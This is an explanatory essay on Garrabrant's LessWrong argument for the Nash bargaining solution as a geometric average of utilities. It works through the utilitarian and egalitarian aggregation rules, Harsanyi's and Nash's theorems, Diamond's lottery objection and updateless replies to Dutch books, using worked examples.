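# Garrabrant's "Utilitarianism Meets Egalitarianism" and the geometric averaging of utilities

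## The problem of combining several people's preferences

Geometric aggregation is a rule for making one choice on behalf of several people who want different things. Each person has a utility for each option, which is a number for how well the option satisfies that person's preferences. The rule multiplies everyone's utilities for each option and picks the option with the highest product. If everyone counts equally, this is the Nash bargaining solution, which the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950 as the deal that two rational bargainers should reach.

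Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician who works on the theory of rational agents, argued for the rule in *Utilitarianism Meets Egalitarianism*, an essay he published on 21 November 2022 on LessWrong, a forum for writing on rationality and artificial intelligence. He described it as "mostly propaganda for the Nash Bargaining solution". The essay is the first of eight posts in his series *Geometric Rationality* (2022). Garrabrant uses the series title as a name for a family of techniques that tend to maximise a geometric average where most theories maximise an ordinary one. He includes Kelly betting, which sizes bets so that wealth grows as fast as possible in the long run, and Thompson sampling, in which an agent tries each action with the probability that it is the best one.

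The first post defends a rule that is much less well known than its two rivals, which are adding up people's utilities and looking only at whoever does worst. Garrabrant objects that both rivals depend on a quantity nobody knows how to measure.

### What a utility number means

Suppose Ann and Ben will spend a free day together and can go on a hike, go to a concert or stay at home. Ann likes the hike best, then the concert, then home. This ranking does not show how she would choose between lotteries, which are options that yield different outcomes with stated probabilities. To learn that, we can ask whether she would rather have the concert for certain or a lottery that gives the hike with probability p and a day at home otherwise. Suppose she is indifferent when p is 1/4. If home counts as 0 for her and the hike as 8, the concert must count as 2, since a one-in-four chance of 8 is worth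 2 on average.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that this procedure works for anyone whose preferences meet four conditions, called the VNM axioms. The first is that she can compare any two lotteries. The second is that if she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C. The third is that no outcome is so good or so bad that the tiniest chance of it outweighs everything else. The fourth is the independence axiom, which Garrabrant disputes. It says that mixing the same third option into two lotteries never reverses her preference between them. Such a person has a VNM utility function, which assigns numbers to outcomes so that she always prefers the lottery with the higher expected number, the average weighted by probability.

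The 0 and the 8 were arbitrary. With 100 for home and 180 for the hike, the concert would come out at 120, and Ann would make exactly the same choices. In general, if u is a utility function for her, so is a·u + b, for any positive a and any b. Celsius and Fahrenheit likewise differ in both their zero and the size of a degree. But we can use the same thermometer in two towns, and we have no instrument that measures Ann's and Ben's utilities on a common scale. Ben loves the concert and is indifferent between staying at home and hiking, so his numbers might be 3 for the concert and 0 for the other two. We can't tell from Ann's 8 and Ben's 3 which of them cares more. Garrabrant writes, "Utility functions are not a real thing." The numbers are a way of writing down preferences, which are real.

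One way to make the numbers comparable is to rescale each person's utilities so that their worst option gets 0 and their best gets 1. But this assumes that everyone has the same amount at stake, even if one person is choosing between two brands of tea and another between prison and freedom. The numbers would also depend on which options are available. If Ann were given a new option much worse than her others, the gap between her hike and her concert would shrink, although her feelings about either had not changed.

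### Two rules behind a veil of ignorance

Garrabrant introduces both utilitarianism and egalitarianism through the veil of ignorance, an imagined position in which you choose for a group without knowing which member you will be. The phrase comes from the philosopher John Rawls, but the economist John Harsanyi had already used the same device to argue for maximising average utility.

A utilitarian behind the veil is uncertain who she is, so she assigns a probability to being each person and maximises what Garrabrant calls "expected expected utility". The inner expectation is over how the world goes and any dice she decides to roll, and the outer one is over who she is. The probabilities act as weights that set each person's share of influence, and she chooses the option with the highest weighted sum of expected utilities. With equal weights and the numbers above, the hike gives Ann 8 and Ben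 0, and the concert gives Ann 2 and Ben 3, so she chooses the hike, which totals 8 to the concert's 5.

An egalitarian, in Garrabrant's usage, wants to do tolerably well whoever she turns out to be, so she maximizes the lowest expected utility in the group. Sometimes several options tie, or one person is already as well off as she can be. Garrabrant's full version therefore proceeds in rounds. After each round, it sets aside the people who can't be made better off without pushing someone below the minimum reached so far, then maximizes the lowest expected utility among the rest. He leaves open how this would work for infinitely many people.

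The egalitarian rule often requires a lottery. If Ann and Ben hike with probability p and otherwise go to the concert, Ann's expected utility is 2 + 6p and Ben's is 3 − 3p. These are equal at p = 1/9, where each is about 2.7, and any other probability leaves one of them with less. The utilitarian rule never needs a lottery, because the total for a lottery is an average of the totals for its outcomes and so cannot exceed the largest of them.

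### Weights, zero points and scaling factors

To apply either rule one has to fill in some blanks. Garrabrant lists three:

1. the weights, or the probability of being each person;
2. the zero point for each person, the situation that counts as utility 0;
3. the scaling factor for each person, the positive number that fixes the unit of her utility.

The utilitarian rule requires weights and scaling factors. It doesn't require zero points, because moving Ann's zero adds the same constant to every option's total. The sum multiplies each person's utility by both her weight and her scaling factor, so only their product matters. Garrabrant says this makes two separate problems look like one. Ann's weight represents how likely you are to be her, while her scaling factor represents how large a unit of her satisfaction is. A utilitarian who assigns Ann a single coefficient has answered both questions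 without saying how.

The egalitarian rule requires zero points and scaling factors. It does not depend on how probable each person is, but the commenter jsd pointed out under Garrabrant's post that one still has to know who is in the group to take the minimum over its members.

Garrabrant illustrates the problem with two characters from *Sesame Street*. Cookie Monster gets "a bazillion utility" for every cookie, so his utility far exceeds everyone else's and the utilitarian rule puts nearly all resources into cookies. Oscar the Grouch hates everything, and the best world available gives him a bazillionth of a unit. He is always the worst-off person, so the egalitarian rule puts nearly all resources into moving him from zero to a bazillionth. Neither character needs to have unusual preferences. Multiplying an ordinary person's utilities by a large enough number turns him into Cookie Monster,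 and dividing them by that number turns him into Oscar, provided they start at zero or above. Subtracting a large constant from anyone's utilities also distorts the egalitarian rule, because it makes him the worst-off person in every possible world.

Garrabrant thinks the weights and the zero point are easier to settle than the scaling factors. Choosing the weights seems to him close to an empirical question, like asking what prior probability you would have assigned to being a given person. He does not think the weights should all be equal, because people "exist to different extents", especially possible future people who may never be born. The zero point seems to him to be a default world that the group could bring about. On scaling factors he writes "I got nothing", which the researcher Abram Demski read as rhetorical, since the post goes on to derive a set of them. Another commenter,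 tailcalled, suggested that the effort of acting might supply a unit, but did not insist that this was a good solution. It would work only if effort were equally burdensome for everyone, and judging that requires another comparison between people.

### The geometric rule

Garrabrant's way out is a rule for which the missing input makes no difference. Write u₁, u₂, … for the expected utilities that an option gives to each person, measured from that person's zero point, and w₁, w₂, … for the weights, which add up to 1. The geometric rule is to choose the option, lotteries included, with the highest value of

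u₁^w₁ × u₂^w₂ × … × uₙ^wₙ

Suppose someone measures Ben's utility in units a quarter of the size, so that all his numbers are four times as large. Every option's score is then multiplied by 4 to the power of Ben's weight, so the order of the options doesn't change. *Unpacking Geometric Rationality*, another LessWrong user's December 2025 explanation of the series, compares this to Alice earning dollars and Bob earning yen. The product of their incomes is in dollar-yen, a meaningless unit, but one can still find the largest product without an exchange rate.

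For Ann and Ben with equal weights, the product (2 + 6p)(3 − 3p) is largest when p, the probability of the hike, is 1/3. The table gives p under each rule, first for the original numbers and then with one input changed at a time.

| Change | Utilitarian | Egalitarian | Geometric |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (equal weights; home is zero for both) | 1 | 1/9 | 1/3 |
| Scaling factor: Ben's numbers times four | 0 | 5/9 | 1/3 |
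| Zero point: Ann's moves from home to the concert | 1 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Weights: 0.3 for Ann, 0.7 for Ben | 0 | 1/9 | 1/15 |

The second row illustrates Garrabrant's argument. Rescaling the utilities, which is only a change of notation, switches the utilitarian choice from the hike with certainty to the concert with certainty. It also changes the egalitarian choice substantially, but leaves the geometric one the same. Garrabrant also proves that all three rules agree for suitable scaling factors.

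The third row is less favorable to the geometric rule, since Ann's share of the day goes up merely because the starting point for counting her gains has moved. The rule stops Cookie Monster and Oscar from swaying the result through their choice of units, but someone who can influence where the zero points lie can still sway it. Zero points also cause a technical problem, because two losses multiplied together make a positive number. The rule therefore applies only to options that leave nobody below zero, and *Unpacking Geometric Rationality* treats the need for that filter as a real drawback.

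### Disputes over the definitions

Several readers objected to how the post describes the two positions it compares. Anthony DiGiovanni said that its utilitarian, who wants "to satisfy everyone's goals", is unusual. Most utilitarians, he thought, want to maximise welfare, which is different from satisfying goals. If someone kicks a puppy and you never hear of it, this frustrates your goals but arguably doesn't reduce your welfare. He borrowed a more extreme case from the writer Brian Tomasik. If 99.99% of all agents wanted only more paperclips, few utilitarians would feel a duty to make paperclips, leaving aside any strategic reason to keep such agents happy.

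Caspar Oesterheld, who works on game theory, replied that "utilitarianism" nearly always refers to preferences in social choice theory, the formal study of collective decisions, but more often refers to pleasure and pain in ethics. He thought economists had a reason for their usage, since the VNM axioms give numbers for preferences a fairly solid foundation, which both Harsanyi and Nash relied on, and he knew of no comparable foundation for numbers that measure pleasure. Garrabrant agreed that he should have said he meant preference utilitarianism, but he doubted that one can cleanly set strategic reasons aside in the paperclip case. DiGiovanni answered by comparing a world in which the paperclip-lovers have as much bargaining power as everybody else with one in which they are locked in a box. On many views, he said, their wishes might count in the first world but not in the second, unless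 they can suffer.

Garrabrant's argument starts from the fact that different people's VNM utilities have no common unit. A utilitarian who believes that pleasure comes in real amounts, comparable between Ann and Ben, already has the scaling factors needed to add their utilities. Given Oesterheld's remark, she has to say how she would measure those amounts. Garrabrant also argues that one might want the Nash solution for the sake of fairness even if utilities were comparable, but that is a moral claim, and the lack of a common unit does not support it.

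The word "egalitarianism" drew a similar complaint. A commenter, SMK, called the definition nonstandard and said that maximising the worst case is the decision rule behind Rawls's theory of justice. Rawls regarded that theory as egalitarian, but others, including the economist John Roemer in *Egalitarianism against the Veil of Ignorance*, have disputed this. The complaint seems fair, because someone who values equality for its own sake cares about the gap between the best and worst off, whereas the basic worst-case rule ranks a group with utilities of 5 and 6 no higher than one with 5 and 600. Garrabrant defends the name on the grounds that when lotteries are available, the rule tends to bring everyone to the same expected utility, as it did with Ann and Ben. He calls equal utility for all "arguably the true spirit of egalitarianism", though people's utilities can be called equal only once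 the units have been fixed.

Charlie Steiner objected to the veil itself. He argued that humans are physical systems, and that assigning one a utility function means building a model of it. Which model is best depends on prior choices, such as which reference computer to use when judging a model's simplicity, and people can reach an impasse over what someone "really wants" or even over which systems are human. Choosing from behind the veil would mean picking the best model without making any such choices, which he considered "actually nonsense". In practice, people bring their own assumptions behind the veil without noticing. An agent with something to gain might even make itself recognisable there by choosing modelling assumptions that only it would endorse when modelled according to them.

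If Steiner is right, the problem affects every rule in the table, because all of them take the list of people and their preferences as given. It is therefore no reason to prefer adding to multiplying. It does weaken Garrabrant's interpretation of the weights as probabilities of being someone, but the formula can be defended without that interpretation. *Unpacking Geometric Rationality* suggests that an agent that knows who it is may still accept a Nash bargain because it needs the other party's help and must offer enough to get it. On that account, the weights represent something like votes or shares in a company, so nobody has to imagine being someone else.

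### Reception

"Utilitarianism Meets Egalitarianism" has 121 points on LessWrong. Four later posts in Garrabrant's series have more, led by "Tyranny of the Epistemic Majority" (191) and "Geometric Rationality is Not VNM Rational" (185). The post also reached the final round of the site's review of 2022, a vote in January 2024 that *Vote in the LessWrong Review* described as a signal of which posts had been most important. According to *Voting Results for the 2022 Review*, 168 of the year's 5,330 posts reached that round and 333 people voted. The post came 121st and "Tyranny of the Epistemic Majority" came 17th. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, reviewed "Tyranny of the Epistemic Majority" and commented under "Utilitarianism Meets Egalitarianism" that most of his thoughts applied there too. He saw a decent chance that the series was the most important contribution of the year, but he was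 not at all confident of it and felt stuck on how to apply the ideas or confirm that they were right.

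## The case for multiplying utilities

Garrabrant's main result concerns the scaling factors, the only input he couldn't supply. Suppose we have a weight and a zero point for each person, the group can use lotteries, and at least one option leaves everyone above zero. Then some choice of scaling factors makes the utilitarian and egalitarian rules recommend the same option. That option has the highest weighted product of utilities, so we can find it with the geometric rule without knowing the scaling factors beforehand.

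### Three outings

Ann and Ben have another free day. They count equally, and staying at home is again zero for both. They can go climbing, which gives Ann 6 and Ben 0, or go to a festival, which gives Ann 0 and Ben 1. They can also spend the day at a lake where a band is playing, which gives Ann 4 and Ben 0.6.

In these units the utilitarian rule picks the climb, because its total utility is 6 and the lake's is 4.6. The egalitarian rule picks a lottery with a 23% chance of the lake and a 77% chance of the festival, which gives each of them an expected utility of about 0.91. The geometric rule picks the lake, whose product is 2.4. The climb and the festival both have a product of zero, and no lottery does better than the lake.

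Dividing Ann's numbers by 4 and Ben's by 0.6 makes the lake worth exactly 1 to each of them. The climb then gives Ann 1.5 and Ben 0, and the festival gives Ann 0 and Ben 1.67. The lake has the highest total and the highest minimum, so it wins under all three rules.

| Units | Utilitarian | Egalitarian | Geometric |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | Climb | 23% lake, 77% festival | Lake |
| Ann's divided by 4, Ben's by 0.6 | Lake | Lake | Lake |
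| Ben's original numbers times 100 | Festival | 90% climb, 10% lake | Lake |

In the last row, the utilitarian choice has moved towards Ben and the egalitarian choice towards Ann. Larger numbers for Ben make his gains add more to the total, but they also make him look well off already. *Egalitarian and Utilitarian Social Contracts* (2010), a blog post on game theorist Ken Binmore's book *Natural Justice*, has a similar example in which Alice and Bob choose among ten meeting places. Alice tends to prefer the high-numbered places and Bob the low-numbered ones. If their units count equally, the egalitarian rule picks place 6. If Bob's units count double, it picks a mixture of places 7 and 8, while the utilitarian rule picks place 3. The Nash solution is place 7 in both cases.

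### The proof

The proof starts by replacing the product with a sum of logarithms. A logarithm turns multiplication into addition and never reverses an order, so the option with the highest weighted product also has the highest value of

w₁ log u₁ + w₂ log u₂ + … + wₙ log uₙ

We call this sum the score and the best option A. Everyone gets more than zero under A, because a single zero would make the whole product zero, and we assumed that some option has a product above zero. No option with different utilities can tie with A. If one did, a coin flip between the two would give each person the average of her two utilities. The logarithm curve bends downwards, so the log of an average of two different utilities is higher than the average of their logs, and the coin flip would score higher than both options.

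Next, we choose each person's unit so that A gives her a utility of 1. This adds the same constant to every option's score, so A is still the best. Its score is now 0, since the log of 1 is 0, and its weighted average utility is 1.

To see that a utilitarian would accept A, suppose some option B had a higher weighted average, 1 + ε. Consider a lottery that yields B with a small probability p and A otherwise. If B gives a person utility b, the lottery gives her 1 + p(b − 1). The natural log of a number close to 1 is approximately that number minus 1, so the lottery's score is about p times the weighted average of b − 1, which is pε. For small enough p, the score is above A's score of 0. But A has the highest score of any option, lotteries included, so B cannot exist. Garrabrant puts this step in terms of derivatives, which are those of the weighted average and the score with respect to p.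 The argument works even if B would give somebody negative utility, because a small enough chance of B still leaves everyone's expected utility positive.

A is also the egalitarian choice. The lowest utility under A is 1, and no option can give someone more than 1 without giving someone else less than 1. Otherwise its weighted average would be above 1, which we have just ruled out.

The proof requires that every weight be positive and that a best option exist, which it might not if utilities had no upper limit. A is always among the utilitarian's best options, but others may have the same total.

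### Do other options pass both tests?

The proof shows that the Nash solution satisfies both rules for some choice of units. Caspar Oesterheld pointed out in the comments that the proof doesn't rule out other solutions that also satisfy them. Garrabrant replied that his original claim of near-uniqueness might have been wrong, and he edited the post to claim uniqueness only if the egalitarian also insists that everyone end up with the same utility.

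His proof works backward from any option that satisfies both rules and gives everyone the same utility. If we choose units so that this utility is 1, no option has a weighted average above 1, because the starting option is the utilitarian choice. The weighted average of the logs is never more than the log of the weighted average, so no option's weighted average of logs is above 0. The starting option's is exactly 0, so it has the highest product and is the Nash solution. Only the utilities are unique, since several plans might produce them.

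Without the demand for equality, the conditions no longer single out the Nash solution once there are three people. In Garrabrant's counterexample, A, B and C have equal weights and utilities a, b and c. The only limits are that a can be at most 1 and that b² + c² can be at most 1. The Nash solution gives A a utility of 1 and the others about 0.71 each. But the utilitarian and the egalitarian can also both accept an option that gives A 1, B 0.6 and C 0.8, if A's utility is multiplied by 0.1, B's by 0.6 and C's by 0.8. The utilitarian accepts it because no option has a higher total in these units. An egalitarian who looks only at the minimum accepts it because A is the worst off, with 0.1, and no option gives A more. Almost any other efficient split between B and C would pass in the same way.

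The egalitarian rule that proceeds in rounds would reject that option. After setting A aside, it would compare B's rescaled 0.36 with C's 0.64 and shift utility towards B. This version does not always lead to a single answer, a point Garrabrant was unsure about. Suppose three people with equal weights face the limits a + 2b ≤ 3 and a + b + c ≤ 4. The option (1, 1, 2) ties for the highest possible total. The rounds also produce it, because a and b cannot both exceed 1, and c can then rise to 2. Its product is 2, but the product for (1.2, 0.9, 1.9) is about 2.05, so the Nash solution lies elsewhere. The agreement between the two rules therefore singles out the Nash solution for larger groups only if one takes egalitarianism to require equal utilities.

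### What economists had already shown

Garrabrant notes that this is not the most standard argument for Nash bargaining. The standard one comes from Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*. He considered two people who can cooperate in more than one way and asked how much each should expect to gain. He set both utilities to zero for the case of no cooperation, and left the units open. He then wrote down conditions that a reasonable answer should meet. Narahari (2012), in *The Two Person Bargaining Problem*, a set of lecture notes, gives them in their modern form:

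- The deal is Pareto optimal, which means that nobody can do better without someone else doing worse.
- Neither person gets less than they would without a deal.
- Measuring someone's utility from a different zero or in different units does not change the deal.
- Removing options that the pair would not have chosen does not change the deal either. This is called independence of irrelevant alternatives.
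- If the two people's positions are completely symmetric, they gain equally.

Only one rule meets all five conditions, and it is to maximise the product of the two gains.

Nash's proof already contains the central step of Garrabrant's. Nash picks units in which the option with the highest product of utilities gives each person 1. No other option can then have a total above 2, because otherwise some lottery between it and the first option would have a product above 1. Next he draws a square around all the feasible points, symmetric between the two people, with one side along the line where the total is 2. If every point in the square were available, efficiency and symmetry would require the option that gives each person 1. By independence of irrelevant alternatives, that option remains the solution when we remove the unavailable points.

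In Nash's example of a barter between Bill and Jack, the product of their gains is highest when Bill trades a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for Jack's pen, toy and knife. Bill gains 12 units of utility and Jack gains 5. The ball is worth 2 to Bill and only 1 to Jack, so maximizing the sum in these units would leave it with Bill. Giving it to Jack lowers Bill's gain from 14 to 12 and raises Jack's from 4 to 5. The product rises because Jack's gain goes up by a quarter while Bill's goes down by only a seventh. These proportions would be the same if either person's utility were measured in different units.

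The condition about irrelevant alternatives is probably the easiest to doubt. In 1975 Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed a rule that violates it. Their rule measures each person's gain as a fraction of the most that person could have gained, and makes the fractions equal. Ann and Ben would get a lottery with a 94% chance of the lake and a 6% chance of the festival. If the climb became impossible, the most Ann could gain would fall from 6 to 4, and the chance of the lake would drop to 71%. Under the geometric rule, they go to the lake either way. Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule makes the outcome depend on a climb that wouldn't happen in either case, though one could argue that Ann's claim really is weaker once her favourite option has gone.

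The agreement between the two rules is also an old result. Shapley (1967), in *Utility Comparison and the Theory of Games*, held that an outcome is acceptable only if some scaling factors make it "both equitable and efficient", where efficient means it has the highest total. Matveenko, in *Bargaining powers, a surface of weights, and implementation of the Nash bargaining solution*, credits Menahem Yaari with labelling these criteria egalitarian and utilitarian in 1981. Matveenko also proves the result for unequal weights, keeping weights separate from scaling factors, as Garrabrant does.

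Salamanca Lugo, in *A Note on the Free Disposal Assumption and the Egalitarian Solutions*, calls the two-person result very well known and credits it to a 1963 paper by Harsanyi and to Roger Myerson's 1991 textbook. He describes finding the solution by choosing scaling factors and imagining that people can transfer rescaled utility to each other. They then divide the largest possible total equally. If some option gives everyone that share without any transfers, it is the Nash solution. In Ann and Ben's original units, the largest total is 6 and an equal share is 3, but no option gives Ben more than 1. In the rescaled units, the largest total is 2, and the lake gives each of them 1 without transfers. Salamanca Lugo calls factors that reconcile the utilitarian and egalitarian criteria "natural scale factors".

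The theorem was not new in 2022, and Garrabrant presents it only as another way of characterising the Nash solution. He adds the veil of ignorance and the idea that the theorem makes up for the missing scaling factors.

It is less clear how much the agreement should persuade anyone. Most Pareto optimal options are the utilitarian choice in some units and the egalitarian choice in others, so only the requirement that the same units serve both purposes singles out the Nash solution. Those units also depend on which options are available. With the lake available, one unit of Ben's utility trades for 6.7 of Ann's. If the lake closed, the Nash solution would be a coin flip between the climb and the festival, and the rate would be 6. These rates resemble prices, as Matveenko says of Shapley's weights, and don't measure how strongly Ann and Ben feel.

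For two people, the Nash solution is a compromise between the utilitarian and egalitarian rules. *The Nash bargaining solution* (Rachmilevitch 2023) shows that, whatever units one uses, each person's Nash utility lies between what the other two rules would give. Ann's 4 from the lake, for example, lies between 0.91 and 6 in the first row of the table and between 0 and 5.8 in the last. With three people, someone's Nash utility can fall outside that range. Suppose three people divide a pie that would be worth 12 to the first, 6 to the second and 1 to the third if they got all of it. The utilitarian rule gives the second person nothing, and the egalitarian rule gives everyone 0.8. The Nash solution gives each person a third of the pie, which is worth 2 to the second.

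### Dividing $100

The practical difference between adding and multiplying utilities is clearest when people divide something that each values in proportion to the amount. Suppose Ann and Ben have $100 to share, and each values every extra dollar as much as the last. Maximizing a weighted sum of their dollars gives everything to whoever has the larger weight. If the weights are equal, every division is equally good, so no choice of weights makes a $70–$30 split the single best option.

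The geometric rule divides the money in proportion to the weights. If Ann's weight is 0.7, the product is a^0.7 × (100 − a)^0.3, which is highest when her share, a, is $70. This split doesn't depend on how much utility each of them gets from a dollar. The theorem still holds, but only weakly. In the units that reconcile the two rules, every split has the same total, so the utilitarian is indifferent between $70–$30 and any other split.

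Summing utilities also favours sharing money, as a utilitarian can point out, because real people value their first dollar more than their hundredth. But this doesn't help with an object that Ann and Ben can't divide, such as a hat. They can only share chances of getting it, and a VNM utility is always proportional to the chance. The sum rule either gives the hat to one of them or ranks all lotteries equally, whereas the geometric rule gives Ann a 70% chance.

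Geometric weights can also single out options that a weighted sum can only rank level with others. For any Pareto optimal option that leaves everyone above zero, some weighted sum is at its maximum there. Each person's geometric weight is her utility at that option times her coefficient in the sum, divided by the total of these products so that the weights add up to 1. If all the coefficients are positive, the geometric rule with these weights ranks the option above every option with different utilities. For instance, a coin flip between the climb and the lake gives Ann 5 and Ben 0.3. A sum that counts Ben's units 10/3 times as heavily as Ann's ranks this coin flip level with the climb, the lake and every other mixture of the two. Multiplying utilities by coefficients gives 5 for Ann and 1 for Ben, so their geometric weights are 5/6 and 1/6, and with those weights the coin flip beats every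 other option.

Almost any efficient bargain in which everyone gains fits some set of weights, so the geometric rule can describe much of what groups do. But multiplying does not by itself settle which bargain is fair, because people who disagree about the outcome can have the same disagreement about the weights. For example, the group goes to the lake if Ann's weight is anywhere between 0.4 and 2/3, and flips the coin if it is 5/6.

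### The geometric expectation

Later in the series, Garrabrant calls the weighted product a geometric expectation when the weights are probabilities. Behind the veil of ignorance, the Nash solution maximises the geometric expectation of utility over who you might be, but still uses an ordinary expectation over how the world turns out.

Kelly betting maximises the geometric expectation of wealth. A bettor who has to stake all of her $100 on a two-horse race, and thinks the first horse has a 70% chance, should put $70 on it and $30 on the other. The calculation is the same as for Ann and Ben, with probabilities in place of weights. The bookmaker's odds don't affect the split, just as the scaling factors didn't. Garrabrant suspects that people evolved to lean towards this kind of reasoning and that the rationalist community has moved too far away from it.

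The parallel helps explain why the same formula appears in both places, but it gives only limited support for using the formula to combine people's utilities. A Kelly bettor has a reason to multiply because her winnings from one race become her stake in the next, so her wealth grows by multiplication. Ann's and Ben's utilities do not compound this way when they choose how to spend a day.

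## The case for adding utilities, and the dispute over lotteries

A group that multiplies utilities cannot satisfy the VNM axioms, even if each of its members does. The main argument for adding starts from this fact. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, proved that a group must maximise a weighted sum of its members' utilities if it meets three conditions:

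- Each member's preferences satisfy the VNM axioms.
- The group's preferences satisfy them too.
- The group respects unanimity. If everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the group, and if one lottery is better for somebody and worse for nobody, the group prefers it.

None of these conditions explicitly requires adding utilities. The geometric rule meets the first and third, at least when everyone's utility is above zero, so it must violate the second.

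### Why the conditions lead to a sum

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, give a simple proof using coin flips. Suppose Ann might get a book, worth 4 to her, and Ben might get a record, worth 3 to him. Without these presents, each has 0. Compare two coin flips. In the first, heads means that both get their presents and tails means that neither does. In the second, heads means that only Ann gets hers and tails means that only Ben gets his. With either flip, Ann has an even chance of the book and Ben has an even chance of the record. Both are therefore indifferent between the flips, so the group must be too.

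If the group satisfies the VNM axioms, it values a coin flip at the average of its values for the two outcomes. Let the group's value for "no presents" be 0. The first flip is worth half the group's value for both presents, and the second is worth half the sum of its values for the book alone and the record alone. Since the flips are equally good, the group's value for both presents is the sum of its values for each alone.

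The last step is to connect these values to Ann's and Ben's own utilities. When only Ann is affected, the group must share her preference. If she is indifferent between the book and an even chance of something worth 8 to her, the group is too, so whatever is worth twice as much to Ann is worth twice as much to the group. The same goes for Ben. The group's value is therefore a coefficient times Ann's utility plus a coefficient times Ben's.

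The geometric rule is consistent with the first half of this proof. Each flip gives Ann an expected 2 and Ben an expected 1.5, so with equal weights both flips have a product of 3. But both possible results of the second flip have a product of 0, so the rule ranks that flip above either of its results, which no VNM agent does.

Harsanyi's theorem doesn't determine the group's coefficients, since any positive ones meet his conditions, so it doesn't supply the scaling factors that Garrabrant said he couldn't find. Harsanyi answered with an analogy to probability. A rational person has to act as if she had assigned probabilities to hypotheses, even when she has no objective basis for them, and a rational group likewise has to act as if it had compared its members' utilities. On this view, a group without a common unit should judge how its members' utilities compare and then add them.

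Amartya Sen raised a different objection, which Gustafsson and Kowalczyk think is correct. The theorem uses VNM utilities, which may not be proportional to well-being. Suppose a person's utility is the square root of her well-being. If two people have 5 units of well-being each, their total utility is about 4.5. If one has 10 and the other has 0, their total well-being is the same, but their total utility is about 3.2. Adding VNM utilities might therefore favour the worse off, so the theorem alone doesn't establish classical utilitarianism. The objection doesn't support the geometric rule, though, because Garrabrant multiplies the same VNM utilities that Harsanyi adds.

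### Diamond's coin flip

The economist Peter Diamond attacked the second condition in 1967. In his example, a government has one indivisible good and two identical citizens. It can give the good to the first citizen or toss a coin for it. If the government doesn't mind which of them gets the good, the independence axiom requires it to be indifferent between the two policies, because exactly one citizen gets it either way. Many people would say the coin toss is better because it gives both a fair chance. *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions* (Epstein and Segal, 1992) takes this example as its starting point.

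A court has taken this view too. After a ship sank in 1841, a seaman named Holmes helped throw passengers out of an overloaded longboat. The judge at his trial held that the victims should have been chosen by lot, partly because nothing else would guard against partiality. A supporter of adding utilities can accept that reason, because preventing favouritism has good consequences of the ordinary kind. But Diamond argues that the coin would be better even if the government were perfectly honest.

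Harsanyi replied in 1975 that people's genes and circumstances already come from a natural lottery, and he saw no reason why a bureaucrat's lottery should be fairer. Epstein and Segal agree that nobody needs to redistribute genes, but they think this is because a fair lottery has already taken place.

They also found two conditions that could replace the independence axiom. First, if the group is indifferent between two options over which its members disagree, it must prefer a coin flip between them to either option. Second, if the group is indifferent between two options, it must also be indifferent between a 2:1 mixture and a 1:2 mixture of them. With Harsanyi's other conditions, these imply that the group maximises a quadratic function of its members' expected utilities. The product of two people's utilities is quadratic, so the geometric rule qualifies for two people with equal weights.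 With three people, it violates the second condition. The utilities (1, 1, 4) and (2, 2, 1) both have a product of 4, but a 2:1 mixture has a product of 5.33 and a 1:2 mixture has 5.56. One can therefore accept Diamond's whole argument for coin flips without multiplying utilities.

### A couple choosing where to live

Garrabrant rejects the independence axiom openly. For the sake of the argument, he defines a preference as geometrically rational if it ranks every lottery L by

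G over U of [ E over O of U(O) ]

Here O is an outcome of the lottery and U is one of several utility functions, each with its own probability. Garrabrant assumes the utility functions' values lie within a fixed interval. The formula takes the ordinary expectation (E) of each utility function over the outcomes, and then the geometric expectation (G) of those expectations. A VNM agent is the special case with a single utility function.

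A commenter asked why Garrabrant doesn't use the geometric expectation both over outcomes and across people. If he did, and all utilities were positive, the agent would maximise the ordinary expectation of a weighted sum of the logarithms of people's utilities. That sum is a VNM utility function, so the agent would never prefer a lottery to every one of its outcomes. The disagreement with Harsanyi comes entirely from averaging over outcomes first and multiplying across people afterwards.

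In Garrabrant's example, Alice and Bob are a married couple deciding where to spend the rest of their lives. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston, and his preference is strong enough that they would choose Boston if these were the only options. But Bob has an 80% chance of a job offer in California, which would be much better for him and no better than Boston for her. Garrabrant gives no utilities, but the following utilities, weighted equally, fit the story.

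| Plan | Alice | Bob | Product | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Atlanta | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Boston | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| California if possible, otherwise Atlanta | 1.2 | 8.2 | 9.84 | 9.4 |
| California if possible, otherwise Boston | 1 | 8.8 | 8.8 | 9.8 |

Under the geometric rule, Boston beats Atlanta by 4 to 2. But when the couple have an 80% chance of going to California, Atlanta is the better fallback, by 9.84 to 8.8. Bob does so well if they go to California that they let Alice have her way if they don't. Mixing the same chance of California into both options has reversed their order, which the independence axiom forbids. With these numbers, the reversal happens whenever the chance of California is above 2/9. Adding utilities never reverses the order, because California adds the same amount to both plans.

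The couple would also prefer to randomise if California were not an option. Going to Atlanta with probability 1/6 and to Boston otherwise gives a product of about 4.08, slightly more than Boston's 4.

Their choice of fallback conflicts with a principle that seems harder to give up than independence. Both plans lead to California if Bob gets the offer. If he doesn't, the plan they reject leads to Boston, and the plan they choose leads to Atlanta, which they rank lower. So by their own ranking, the rejected plan turns out at least as well whether or not he gets the offer. *Utilitarianism is Implied by Social and Individual Dominance* uses a principle of this kind, called statewise dominance, along with other axioms, to derive the expected-utility form for a whole society. Garrabrant has to reject that principle too, or deny that the couple's ranking of Boston and Atlanta still applies once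 California has been a possibility.

### The Dutch book and the updateless reply

An agent with inconsistent preferences may be vulnerable to a Dutch book, a series of trades that each look good to the agent but together leave it worse off. Suppose Alice and Bob choose Atlanta as their fallback, and then the job falls through. Someone then offers to let them switch to Boston for a penny. If they apply the geometric rule again, Boston beats Atlanta by 4 to 2, and they pay. They end up in Boston with a penny less than if they had chosen it as their fallback.

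Garrabrant replies that they would turn the offer down. They are updateless, meaning they follow the policy that looked best before they learned how things would go. When they judge what is fair, they still count the worlds where Bob got the job, even after learning that he didn't. California was four times as likely as the fallback, so they add four times its utilities to those of the city they choose now. Atlanta then scores (4 + 2) × (40 + 1) = 246 and Boston scores (4 + 1) × (40 + 4) = 220, so they stay with Atlanta.

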